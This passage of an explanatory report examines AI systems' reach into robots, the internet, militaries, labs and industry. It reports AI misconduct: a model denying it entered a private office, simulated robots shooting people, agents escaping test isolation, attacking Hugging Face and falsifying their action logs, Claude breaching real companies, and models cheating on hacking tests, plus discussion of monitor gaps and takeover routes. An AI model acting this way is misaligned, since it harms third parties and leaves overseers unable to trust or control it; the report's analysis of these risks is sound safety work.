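Results varied widely by task. In every attempt, every model walked the robot to its goal without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought in. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. The laundry may have been so hard because clothes change shape whenever the robot touches them.

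The conveyor task is the closest of the ten to factory work. A perfect score on it after five practice rounds is impressive, but the task was simulated. In a real factory, a part might be greasy or slightly bent, and a robot's joints wear out.

### Speed and price

Astra thinks far too slowly to control many robots in real time. In one test the Galbot Team ran, 30 seconds of walking took 250 requests to the model, which averaged 39.86 seconds each:

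250 × 39.86 s = 9,965 s, or about 2 hours 46 minutes

The simulated robot could wait for each reply because the researchers paused the physics simulation during each request. A real robot would have fallen over long before the second reply arrived. According to Huxiu, a four-legged robot lasted five seconds when Astra directly controlled its legs at 50 commands a second. Berman and colleagues estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would require about 83 decisions a second, but the models they tested made fewer than one every two seconds.

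A robot arm bolted to a bench can stay still while it waits for the model's next command, because it doesn't have to keep its balance. In the RoboColiseum tests on following instructions, the standard system averaged 32.5 minutes per task. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58 minutes and the success rate fell from 90% to 80%. A robot this slow could still open a valve or load a machine overnight, but it couldn't chase anyone or react in time to someone unplugging it.

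Direct control is also expensive. The Galbot Team used 1.13 billion tokens, the small units in which a model processes text and images, on 50 attempts with Astra alone, or about 23 million per attempt. Letting π0.5 propose the movements cut the total by almost half. Toropov paid around $5 for each attempt at moving one object into a container. The cost per attempt may fall quickly, since *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that Astra robot agents achieved a 14% higher success rate with 65% fewer tokens.

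Researchers disagree about whether general-purpose models will ever replace specialised ones. One doctoral student told Williams that a single large model could well do both the reasoning and the movements. Another doubted that Astra would replace all the specialised models, because it is slow to respond to sudden changes and much too big to run on board a robot. The outcome may matter less for AI's reach than it does for robotics companies, because a slow model can already set goals for a fast one, as in Galbot's combined system. *VICTR* also suggests training small, fast models to imitate the large ones and run on the robot itself.

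Recent progress has been very fast. Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models, ranks models on an index that combines several tests. General-purpose models hold the top two places in the index, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). On the five benchmarks it has followed longest, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, and then to 43% in the three months to November.

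Playground's more dramatic headline figure is that capability rose more than ninefold in those three months. The figure is based on the best system's odds of beating an older robot model called π0, and odds exaggerate changes near the top of a scale. For example, a ninefold rise in the odds, from 11.5 to 1 to about 104 to 1, raises the chance of winning only from 92% to 99%. Playground also says that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. If the recent pace holds, it expects that within a year the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading test with real robots, taking minutes and costing about $12 for each. Three months is a short period on which to base a forecast for a year, especially when two model releases account for much of the rise.

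### Good conduct on paper and in a body

A model that behaves well in conversation may behave less well when it controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday situations. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless when responding to written descriptions of the situations, but did much worse when controlling a simulated robot in them.

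In one scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had gone in. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they caution that the rates don't reflect how often these failures would happen in the real world.

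The models reportedly often failed to understand their surroundings, which could explain the incident with the knife. A model might know that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still not recognise what it is holding or who is in front of it. Better perception might fix that. The false denials are harder to attribute to poor perception, because they include only cases where the model at least suspected the truth. They are also more relevant to takeover, since people who supervise robots remotely may have to rely partly on the AI's own account of where it has been.

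Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, had models control an armed delivery robot in simulation. The models' only task was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking a warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then continued the delivery. In another scene, a man assaulted a member of staff, and Gemini 4 Neon shot him in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone, though they might have suspected a test.

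Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026) describes RoboHarm, an experiment in which researchers repeatedly told three AI systems controlling real robot arms to carry out five hazardous tasks. The systems explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. The rate is hard to interpret because one of the three was a specialised robot model, which produces movements and may have no way to express a refusal. Systems that didn't refuse also didn't necessarily complete the task.

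None of these models was trying to take power. The knife incident looks like a mistake, and the RoboHarm systems were doing what people told them to do. But given these results, a developer who has tested a model thoroughly in text can't assume that it will behave as well when a customer connects it to a machine, which the customer can do without asking the developer.

### Unfamiliar machines, repairs and fleets

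Learning to use a robot no longer seems to take long for an AI that already has access to the robot's interface. Project Fetch took about 12 minutes, and the humanoid test allowed five practice rounds per task. In the earlier illustration, which used invented numbers, an AI in a broad-access setting needed 20 days to acquire the reach it lacked. The two experiments suggest that connecting to an ordinary commercial robot would take very little of that time, although doing delicate work with it might take much longer or be impossible for now.

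The experiments provide much less evidence about how an AI would gain access to a robot's interface. At Anthropic, a researcher physically plugged the laptop into the robot and approved each command. A hostile AI would have to steal a password, find a security flaw or persuade someone to connect it. Intelligence alone would not let it control machines that have no programming interface or robots that accept commands only from their manufacturer.

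Repair is the most important skill for an AI trying to survive without people, but it remains largely untested. Repairing a robot requires diagnosing a fault in a worn machine, undoing stuck fasteners and handling cables, often in a tight space. Fitting a clean part onto a cart tests only a little of this. A model that can't reliably put a dish in a rack probably can't replace a damaged motor yet.

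In these experiments, the model also controlled only one robot at a time. Running a thousand might be easy if each could work alone, since the AI could assign a separate copy of itself to each robot. At Toropov's price, having a million robots move one object each would cost about $5 million, though an AI using stolen computers would avoid that cost. But to build something together, robots would have to share tools, wait for one another and recover when one dropped a part, and errors that are tolerable in a single robot could hold up all the others.

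If the model controlling a hijacked fleet is too big to run inside a robot, it has to send its instructions over a network, so people could also stop the robots by cutting the connection. Small models on board would remove that weakness, and robotics companies have a commercial reason to install them, because customers want robots that keep working when the internet goes down.

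## The internet and computer access that developers give their models

The models in those experiments controlled robots over a network, so access to robots depends partly on access to the internet. Developers have widened their models' internet access in steps since 2021, and today's strongest models already have it.

### From reading the web to holding accounts

In December 2021 OpenAI described WebGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it had trained to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model could type search queries, follow links and scroll, then write an answer from what it had found. That puts it on the read-only step of the ladder. Following a link should only fetch a page, but on some badly built websites it can also delete a file or log a user out.

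In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the model read live web pages, run code it had written, and use other companies' services, such as Expedia for travel and Instacart for groceries. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that could operate an ordinary computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor, and in January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which did the same in a web browser. During 2025 and 2026, agents that write and run code became everyday tools for programmers. Customers also let agents work inside their email, calendars and files, often under the customer's own login.

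Developers gave their models internet access in steps, and each step looked safe because the model was plainly far from human level. Later models started with the access that earlier ones had, so nobody ever had to decide that a human-level AI should go online. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, one reader asked whether the company had just let an AI out of its box. Another answered that OpenAI had no AGI to let out yet, which was true, but models kept their web access as they improved.

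Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by February 2026. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many of the 700 million only ask questions, so fewer let a model run code or use their accounts. Staff at the AI companies use agents much more heavily, and OpenAI has published figures on this.

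### Why companies connect their models

A model that can read a customer's email and look things up is worth more than one that can't. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, gives this as the main reason AI companies connect their models to so much. It notes that Microsoft and Apple already ship devices and software with AI that sees people's email, photos and calendars. Smaller firms tend to connect each new model to every tool they can as soon as the model is released. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a company that held back would lose ground to a more reckless one, much as Ngo had predicted for a competitive market.

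The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how briefly a company may hold a model back. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, preliminary evidence emerged on August 7 that Astra might have "critical" hacking abilities, the most serious level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI confined the model to higher-security research environments and slowed its release. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company had concluded by September 1 that Astra did reach the critical level, but said it would soon release the model broadly, with the strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first evidence emerged. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and had to persuade investors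 that they were growing fast and governments that their models were safe.

The model was available to the public within a month, even though OpenAI had placed it in the most serious category. OpenAI may have fixed much of what worried it in those 27 days.

### Whether isolation was ever a real option

Yudkowsky and Soares recall that about fifteen years ago, sceptics often told them nobody would be dumb enough to give an advanced AI much freedom. They replied that a developer could easily isolate an AI by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never going near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless", because people build AI to change the world.

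Suppose the AI may talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. To build anything that humans couldn't have invented, Alice will have to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. Unlike the AI-box role-plays, this argument doesn't depend on the AI manipulating her. If the argument is right, the AI is useful and dangerous through the same channel, so a developer can't block the danger without losing the usefulness. On this account, companies dropped isolation because it could never have given them what they wanted.

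Some people who favoured boxing accept that no box would hold a vastly superhuman AI, but object that safety researchers then treated boxing as not worth asking for. If nobody with influence asked companies to keep their models offline, it seems odd to complain that the companies didn't. One of these critics had proposed training a model on data that never mentioned people or computers, keeping it in a sealed environment, checking the games and artwork it produced, and then selling them. Safety researchers told him this would gain only a little time. A few months later, he says, some of them saw it as a reasonable compromise compared with what companies were actually doing.

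The proposal had its own problems, since a model that had never read about people might struggle to make things they would buy, and a clever one might work out that people existed anyway. Another critic conceded that companies would probably have resisted boxing even if safety researchers had pressed for it.

Both accounts could be partly right. The argument about Alice is stronger for a superintelligence whose designs nobody can check than for the first human-level AI, because human experts could follow much of what that AI produced, and a delay of a year or two might have been useful at that stage. The commercial record suggests that a campaign for boxing would at best have won such a delay, but we can't know because nobody ran one.

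### Models that never leave the company

A developer can keep a model from the public without isolating it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public one. The company had no plans to release it, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic also said it was less confident than before in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

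According to OpenAI's September report, the company's research staff worked more hours than their agents did until June 2026. By mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. They wrote research code, watched training runs and solved technical problems that people used to take to colleagues. One team stopped holding its regular sessions to help researchers with their experiments. People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and they stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

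In November, OpenAI published newer figures in a second report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received without human help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Use therefore doubled twice in a few months, and Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day.

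These agents have much of the access on the third step of the ladder of reach. They run programs on some of the world's most powerful computers, even where they have no bank account and can't email strangers. Unlike any customer's agent, they also have access to the systems where the next model is being made. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI in roughly this position gains power from inside the company and never needs to escape.

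*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) describes debates inside the two companies, citing more than two dozen people familiar with them. These people said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that researchers have found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The sources are anonymous and the article gives no measurements, so it is hard to tell how badly the tests went.

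Internal use removes some danger, because criminals can't reach the model to misuse it and the model can't gather millions of users who trust it. But it puts the strongest system next to the largest supply of computing power, where only the company's staff and monitoring software can observe it. Outsiders might not learn that a human-level AI existed until it had been working there for months.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had also slowed down, delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Weight security affects a model's access because a thief who copied the weights could give the model any internet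 or computer access he liked, however carefully Anthropic had confined the original.

Another of Amodei's measures directly limits internal access. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research ways of making AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough. His group, the AI Futures Project, estimated with a model that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

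If the first human-level AI comes from a company like these, it will probably go through the same stages as its predecessors. The company would first train it in restricted environments, the only stage at which it would be close to isolated. The company would then use it heavily on its own machines for weeks or months, and finally sell it to customers who connect it to their accounts.

### When models reached more than developers intended

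In July 2026 OpenAI internally tested its models' hacking abilities, with their usual safeguards turned down to measure the full extent of those abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what happened for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

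According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the isolation failed because the models circumvented the controls, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the software that scored them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI later discovered that agents had also compromised its own research computers. On July 20 it shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

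Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30 and a fourth in September, all during hacking exercises built by the same outside firm. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In each case Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic notified those affected, tightened its monitoring, set new requirements for outside testers and agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

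Once online, one model spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they weren't, and stopped when it realised its mistake. When Anthropic reran that episode, the model usually carried on. Another model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept insisting it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned and described it as a mixture of biased reasoning and recklessness.

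Meta reported a similar escape from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Google confirmed that one of its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. There were three companies, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

In another case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access for hacking tests, so they didn't have to escape to get online. It recorded 19 actions that it hadn't authorized. Mythos 5 took most of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

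### What the incidents can and can't establish

A developer's account of the access it intends to give its models is imperfect evidence of what they can reach. OpenAI and Anthropic would both have said beforehand that these models were isolated. But OpenAI's agents crossed a boundary that existed, and the boundary that Anthropic's staff believed was in place was missing before Claude did anything.

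The failures were rare for each run. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found six runs that attacked real systems, or about one in 23,500. But developers now launch runs in enormous numbers. If 50,000 independent runs each had the same small chance, the chance of at least one attack would be:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^50,000 ≈ 88%

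Real runs aren't independent. Four of the six attacked the same target from the same faulty set-up, so incidents would tend to cluster, with longer gaps between clusters. The calculation still shows why a fault that almost never matters in a single run can be serious for a company that runs thousands of agents.

It is reassuring that people discovered all these incidents, though nobody knows how many others remain undiscovered. It is less clear that people stopped the ones they found. The attack on Hugging Face wound down after many agents' runs ended, and the investigators don't know why so many ended at once. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. The fourth took place in January and was discovered about seven months later, in August, whereas the earlier illustration of a takeover in a broad-access setting allowed only 45 days for detection. OpenAI's teams had seen agents breaking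 out of test environments as early as May, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*.

Detection may be faster now that companies are looking for such behaviour. Anthropic says that its new live monitors reliably catch it. But another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. OpenAI's agents had also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the evidence. They don't believe that this agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

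The incidents are also poor evidence about ordinary use because the models had been told to hack something and were running without the safeguards that protect public versions. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond its assigned task or trying to avoid oversight. Cheating is more widespread, however. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model the UK AI Security Institute tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests at least sometimes. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

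These incidents don't settle what a more capable system could do. It might find weaknesses that these models missed, and it might avoid leaving 70,000 messages and files where investigators could read them. One of the investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack a major warning shot and suggests it could be the last. However, these models escaped from software environments on networked computers. Nobody in these cases had tried the much stricter isolation of a locked building with no cable leading out, so the incidents provide no direct evidence that it would fail.

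### Better isolation and what it costs

Several of the failures had ordinary causes that engineers know how to fix. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. A routine check can reveal an open connection. OpenAI's agents found one another through a shared internal service that wasn't designed to keep its users separate.

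OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its system. It now trains models in environments with no internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The company can also halt a model's output in research jobs within 35 seconds of giving the order, far less than the day that the boxed AI's keepers had to respond in the earlier illustration. A fast shutdown only helps once somebody has noticed a problem, but these changes show that a company can build isolation and an off switch when it wants them.

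Few people think isolation will be enough by itself. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments is a "losing battle" if nothing else changes, because agents will be much more capable in six months and will try their hardest to find the remaining holes. She wants models that have no motive to cheat. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the July attack and now monitors all internal use of models with tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

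Isolation also slows work down, though perhaps less than companies fear. After OpenAI moved Astra to higher-security environments in August, the computing power going to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Power going to other models' experiments rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss. If A is the power Astra had been using and B is the power the others had been using, then:

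0.172 × B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

Astra had therefore been using roughly a quarter of the total, yet the total fell by only about 2% because researchers moved to models with fewer restrictions. This means the company loses less by isolating a model, but also that restricting one model may just move the work to another. The company still loses more than processor time, because work on a weaker model may be worth less and teams had to rebuild their routines.

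How much a developer loses by isolating an AI depends heavily on what the developer wants it to do. A mathematical proof needs no internet connection, and a simple program can check it, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. An isolated AI could therefore have produced the machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Programming is harder to do in isolation, but a company could give its agents offline copies of the software they need and inspect their code before using it. An agent that books travel or answers a customer's email can't do its job without outside access.

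Companies could keep their most capable models isolated, use them for some kinds of research, and sell weaker ones with broad access. They would then give up much of the income they expect from their best models, and a competitor with a similar model could take it. Such a policy would probably last only if the leading companies all adopted it or governments required it.

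## AI access to weapons, laboratories and infrastructure

A government could require AI companies to isolate their strongest models, but governments also buy those models. In 2026 the United States arranged to put AI from eight companies on its military's classified networks. OpenAI has let a model design experiments for an automated laboratory to carry out. Power stations and factories seem to rely mostly on software built for a single job.

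A human-level AI that replaced an older general-purpose model would get the access that model had, as successive models did with internet access. But if a missile's guidance program only compares maps with the ground below, someone would have to rebuild the missile's controls before the AI could operate it.

### Models that help military staff

A model that summarises documents for an officer has much less control over weapons than one that selects targets for the officer to approve, and even less than software that steers a weapon by itself. Of these three uses, office work probably has the most users.

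The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, runs an AI platform called GenAI.mil. In May 2026 the department announced that over 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. In late August it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok, offered to 3 million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the approval covers unclassified work and followed months of security testing. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing the department's website, adds in *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* (2026) that neither model may take part in combat operations or targeting.

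It is hard to tell what the agents can do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. But in July a military team was teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents. Different staff may have different tools, or the department may use "agent" to mean something simpler than a program that acts by itself.

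The May announcement was mainly about classified networks. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and five other companies agreed to provide AI on those networks for "lawful operational use", which could include far more than office work. The department mentioned intelligence and help with decisions, but didn't list the tasks or say which other systems the models could access.

### Models that help choose targets

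The best-known American system for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Such systems can combine sensor reports, images and the positions of friendly units to identify likely threats, rank them and suggest which unit should attack. Once somebody has decided, the systems can also write and send the orders. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Maven let 20 people in one army corps do targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. By early 2026, every US combatant command, the top level of military headquarters, had licences for it.

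Maven can use a general-purpose model, though it isn't one. DefenseScoop noted reports that US forces were using Maven and Claude in their campaign against Iran in early 2026. By September, Maven's users had switched to ChatGPT and Grok, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Vincent. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but he didn't name the AI systems. Public accounts don't explain how much of the target selection a general-purpose model does, as opposed to Maven's other software.

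Commanders distinguish AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it (Task & Purpose, *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). The distinction means less if the person approving a strike has no time to check the strike. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

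The staffing figures give some idea of the pressure. If the 20 people handled as many targets as the 2,000 had, staff time per target fell by 99%, so a target that once took 50 hours of work would now take 30 minutes. Much of the saving may have come from routine work such as copying data between systems, which would leave officers enough time to judge each target. But if officers did stop checking, the AI would in effect be in charge, as Sotala warned, and could misdirect an army's attacks. Getting the army to overthrow its own government would be much harder, because the soldiers would notice.

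### Software that steers weapons

Automated weapons are much older than general-purpose models. In the 1980s the United States introduced the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once an operator selects that mode. Early Tomahawk missiles navigated by matching the terrain below them to stored maps. All of these used narrow software, so a human-level AI would not control them by default.

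Newer drone projects could give general-purpose models a larger role. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that turns a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for a fleet of drones. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants the software to work with any make of vehicle (DIU, 2026). Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) said that OpenAI's technology would only translate the commander's words, not operate the drones or choose targets. Google withdrew from the contest after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

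A model that translates orders has less authority than a commander, but every order passes through it. If it mistranslated one, on purpose or by accident, the drones might carry out the wrong order before anyone noticed. The contest's organisers want the operator to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. That would help catch mistranslations, but one person may find it hard to follow a large fleet.

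In November, the Pentagon reported progress on software to let one operator command mixed drone fleets (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. An internal memo sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command's first working capability (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). These accounts don't identify the software that will steer the drones. There is no clear public evidence that US forces let a general-purpose model steer or fire a weapon by itself, but a secret programme could exist without leaving any. Much less is public about China's and Russia's systems.

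### Rules on human control

US policy doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on the subject, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but has never clearly defined the phrase. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that people don't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

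In June 2026 a Senate committee approved a more detailed version in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The military would also have to record how the system selected targets, and log failures and near misses. These requirements would make it easier to detect and stop a hijacked weapon. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

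International rules are further off. On November 21 a United Nations conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Any of the 128 member states could block a decision, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, by which time a human-level AI could easily have arrived.

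Governments have gone furthest toward restricting AI in the case of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. This was a political statement, and neither country can easily verify that the other is following it. The Senate committee's draft would prohibit the US military from using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It leaves out one senator's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well, so an AI could still influence what a president is asked to approve.

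### What a supplier can refuse

AI companies can also set limits through their contracts. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists directing autonomous weapons as one of the company's three red lines. However, the contract's clause on these weapons prohibits the model from independently directing them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

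OpenAI relies more on how it supplies the model. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI's safety software and staff monitor how the military uses it. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which the agreement doesn't allow. This argument is good for a missile that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but weaker for a fleet of drones that fly themselves and need only occasional instructions, because a slow model can direct faster software over a network, as in the robot experiments.

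OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how long a separation can take. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous lethal weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using them for all lawful purposes, and early in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and began replacing Claude. On September 10, more than six months after the dispute peaked in late February, the official in charge told Vincent that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. The official said the work on Maven had moved months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

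An orderly replacement took six months. In an emergency, whoever runs the computers could presumably cut off a model much faster, but the military would lose whatever depended on it, perhaps during a war. Commanders would be reluctant to do that on weak evidence. The Pentagon now uses several companies' models, which makes it easier to drop one of them. This would help less if the models shared a flaw or cooperated with each other.

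The replacement also shows how a human-level AI could get the access an earlier model had. The Pentagon connected different general-purpose models to Maven instead of rebuilding it without them, and Maven's users soon got newer versions of ChatGPT. If OpenAI's next model were human-level, the military would have strong reasons to install it there too.

### Laboratories

In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 designed experiments and machines carried them out. The model then analysed the results and designed the next round. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, and the model found one that cut the cost of a routine laboratory product by 40%.

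People still prepared the materials, loaded and unloaded the machines, and improved some of the procedures. Before anything ran, a separate program checked that the equipment could carry out each design, but this check wouldn't necessarily catch dangerous experiments. Ginkgo could withdraw the model's access between rounds by not running the next batch. Neither company said how long it would take to stop a batch already under way.

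GPT-5 is a general-purpose model that sent designs to the laboratory's software, so a more capable successor could replace it with few changes to the system. The successor would then control machines, the fourth step on the ladder of reach, but only through the laboratory's available procedures and with materials that people had loaded. It couldn't use the same equipment to make a robot or a computer chip. It isn't clear how many laboratories give models this much freedom, or how carefully those that take outside orders check who the customer is and whether it is a person.

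### Power, factories and logistics

AI has controlled some industrial equipment for years. In 2016 Google used an AI system from DeepMind to recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. By 2018 the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors and chose new settings, which the local control system checked against safety limits. Operators could return to ordinary automatic control at any time. The system could only manage cooling, and a new chatbot from Google would not inherit its control of the equipment.

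Amazon announced in 2025 that an AI model called DeepFleet was directing how robots moved across its warehouses. DeepFleet is much larger than an ordinary control program, but it is still narrow, because Amazon built it to manage robot traffic. Amazon can stop using it, but hasn't published how long that would take or how well the warehouses would run without it.

General-purpose models have less direct access to factories. Siemens sells an assistant that uses such a model to draft code for the small computers that control industrial machines. An engineer is supposed to check the code and install it, after which it may run a machine for years. Cutting off the assistant would stop it from writing more code, but the factory would still have to find and replace any harmful code already installed. Vermeer and colleagues' proposal to let human-level AI write robots' software would create the same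 problem.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in several other countries told operators of industrial equipment that large language models almost certainly shouldn't make safety decisions. The advice isn't binding, and it doesn't rule out using the models to advise staff or plan maintenance. Utilities and manufacturers seldom publish details of their control systems, partly for security, so outsiders can't tell how many follow the advice.

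## How many robots there are and how fast the number could grow

An AI with permission to operate every robot in the world would still have trouble getting much physical work done, because most of the world's millions of robots do a single job in one place. Robots that could walk into a power station and repair it are still prototypes at best.

### Robots in use today

Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than twice as many as seven years earlier, and about one for every 1,600 people. The federation, which represents the robotics industry, expects factories to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At that growth rate, yearly installations would take about ten years to double.

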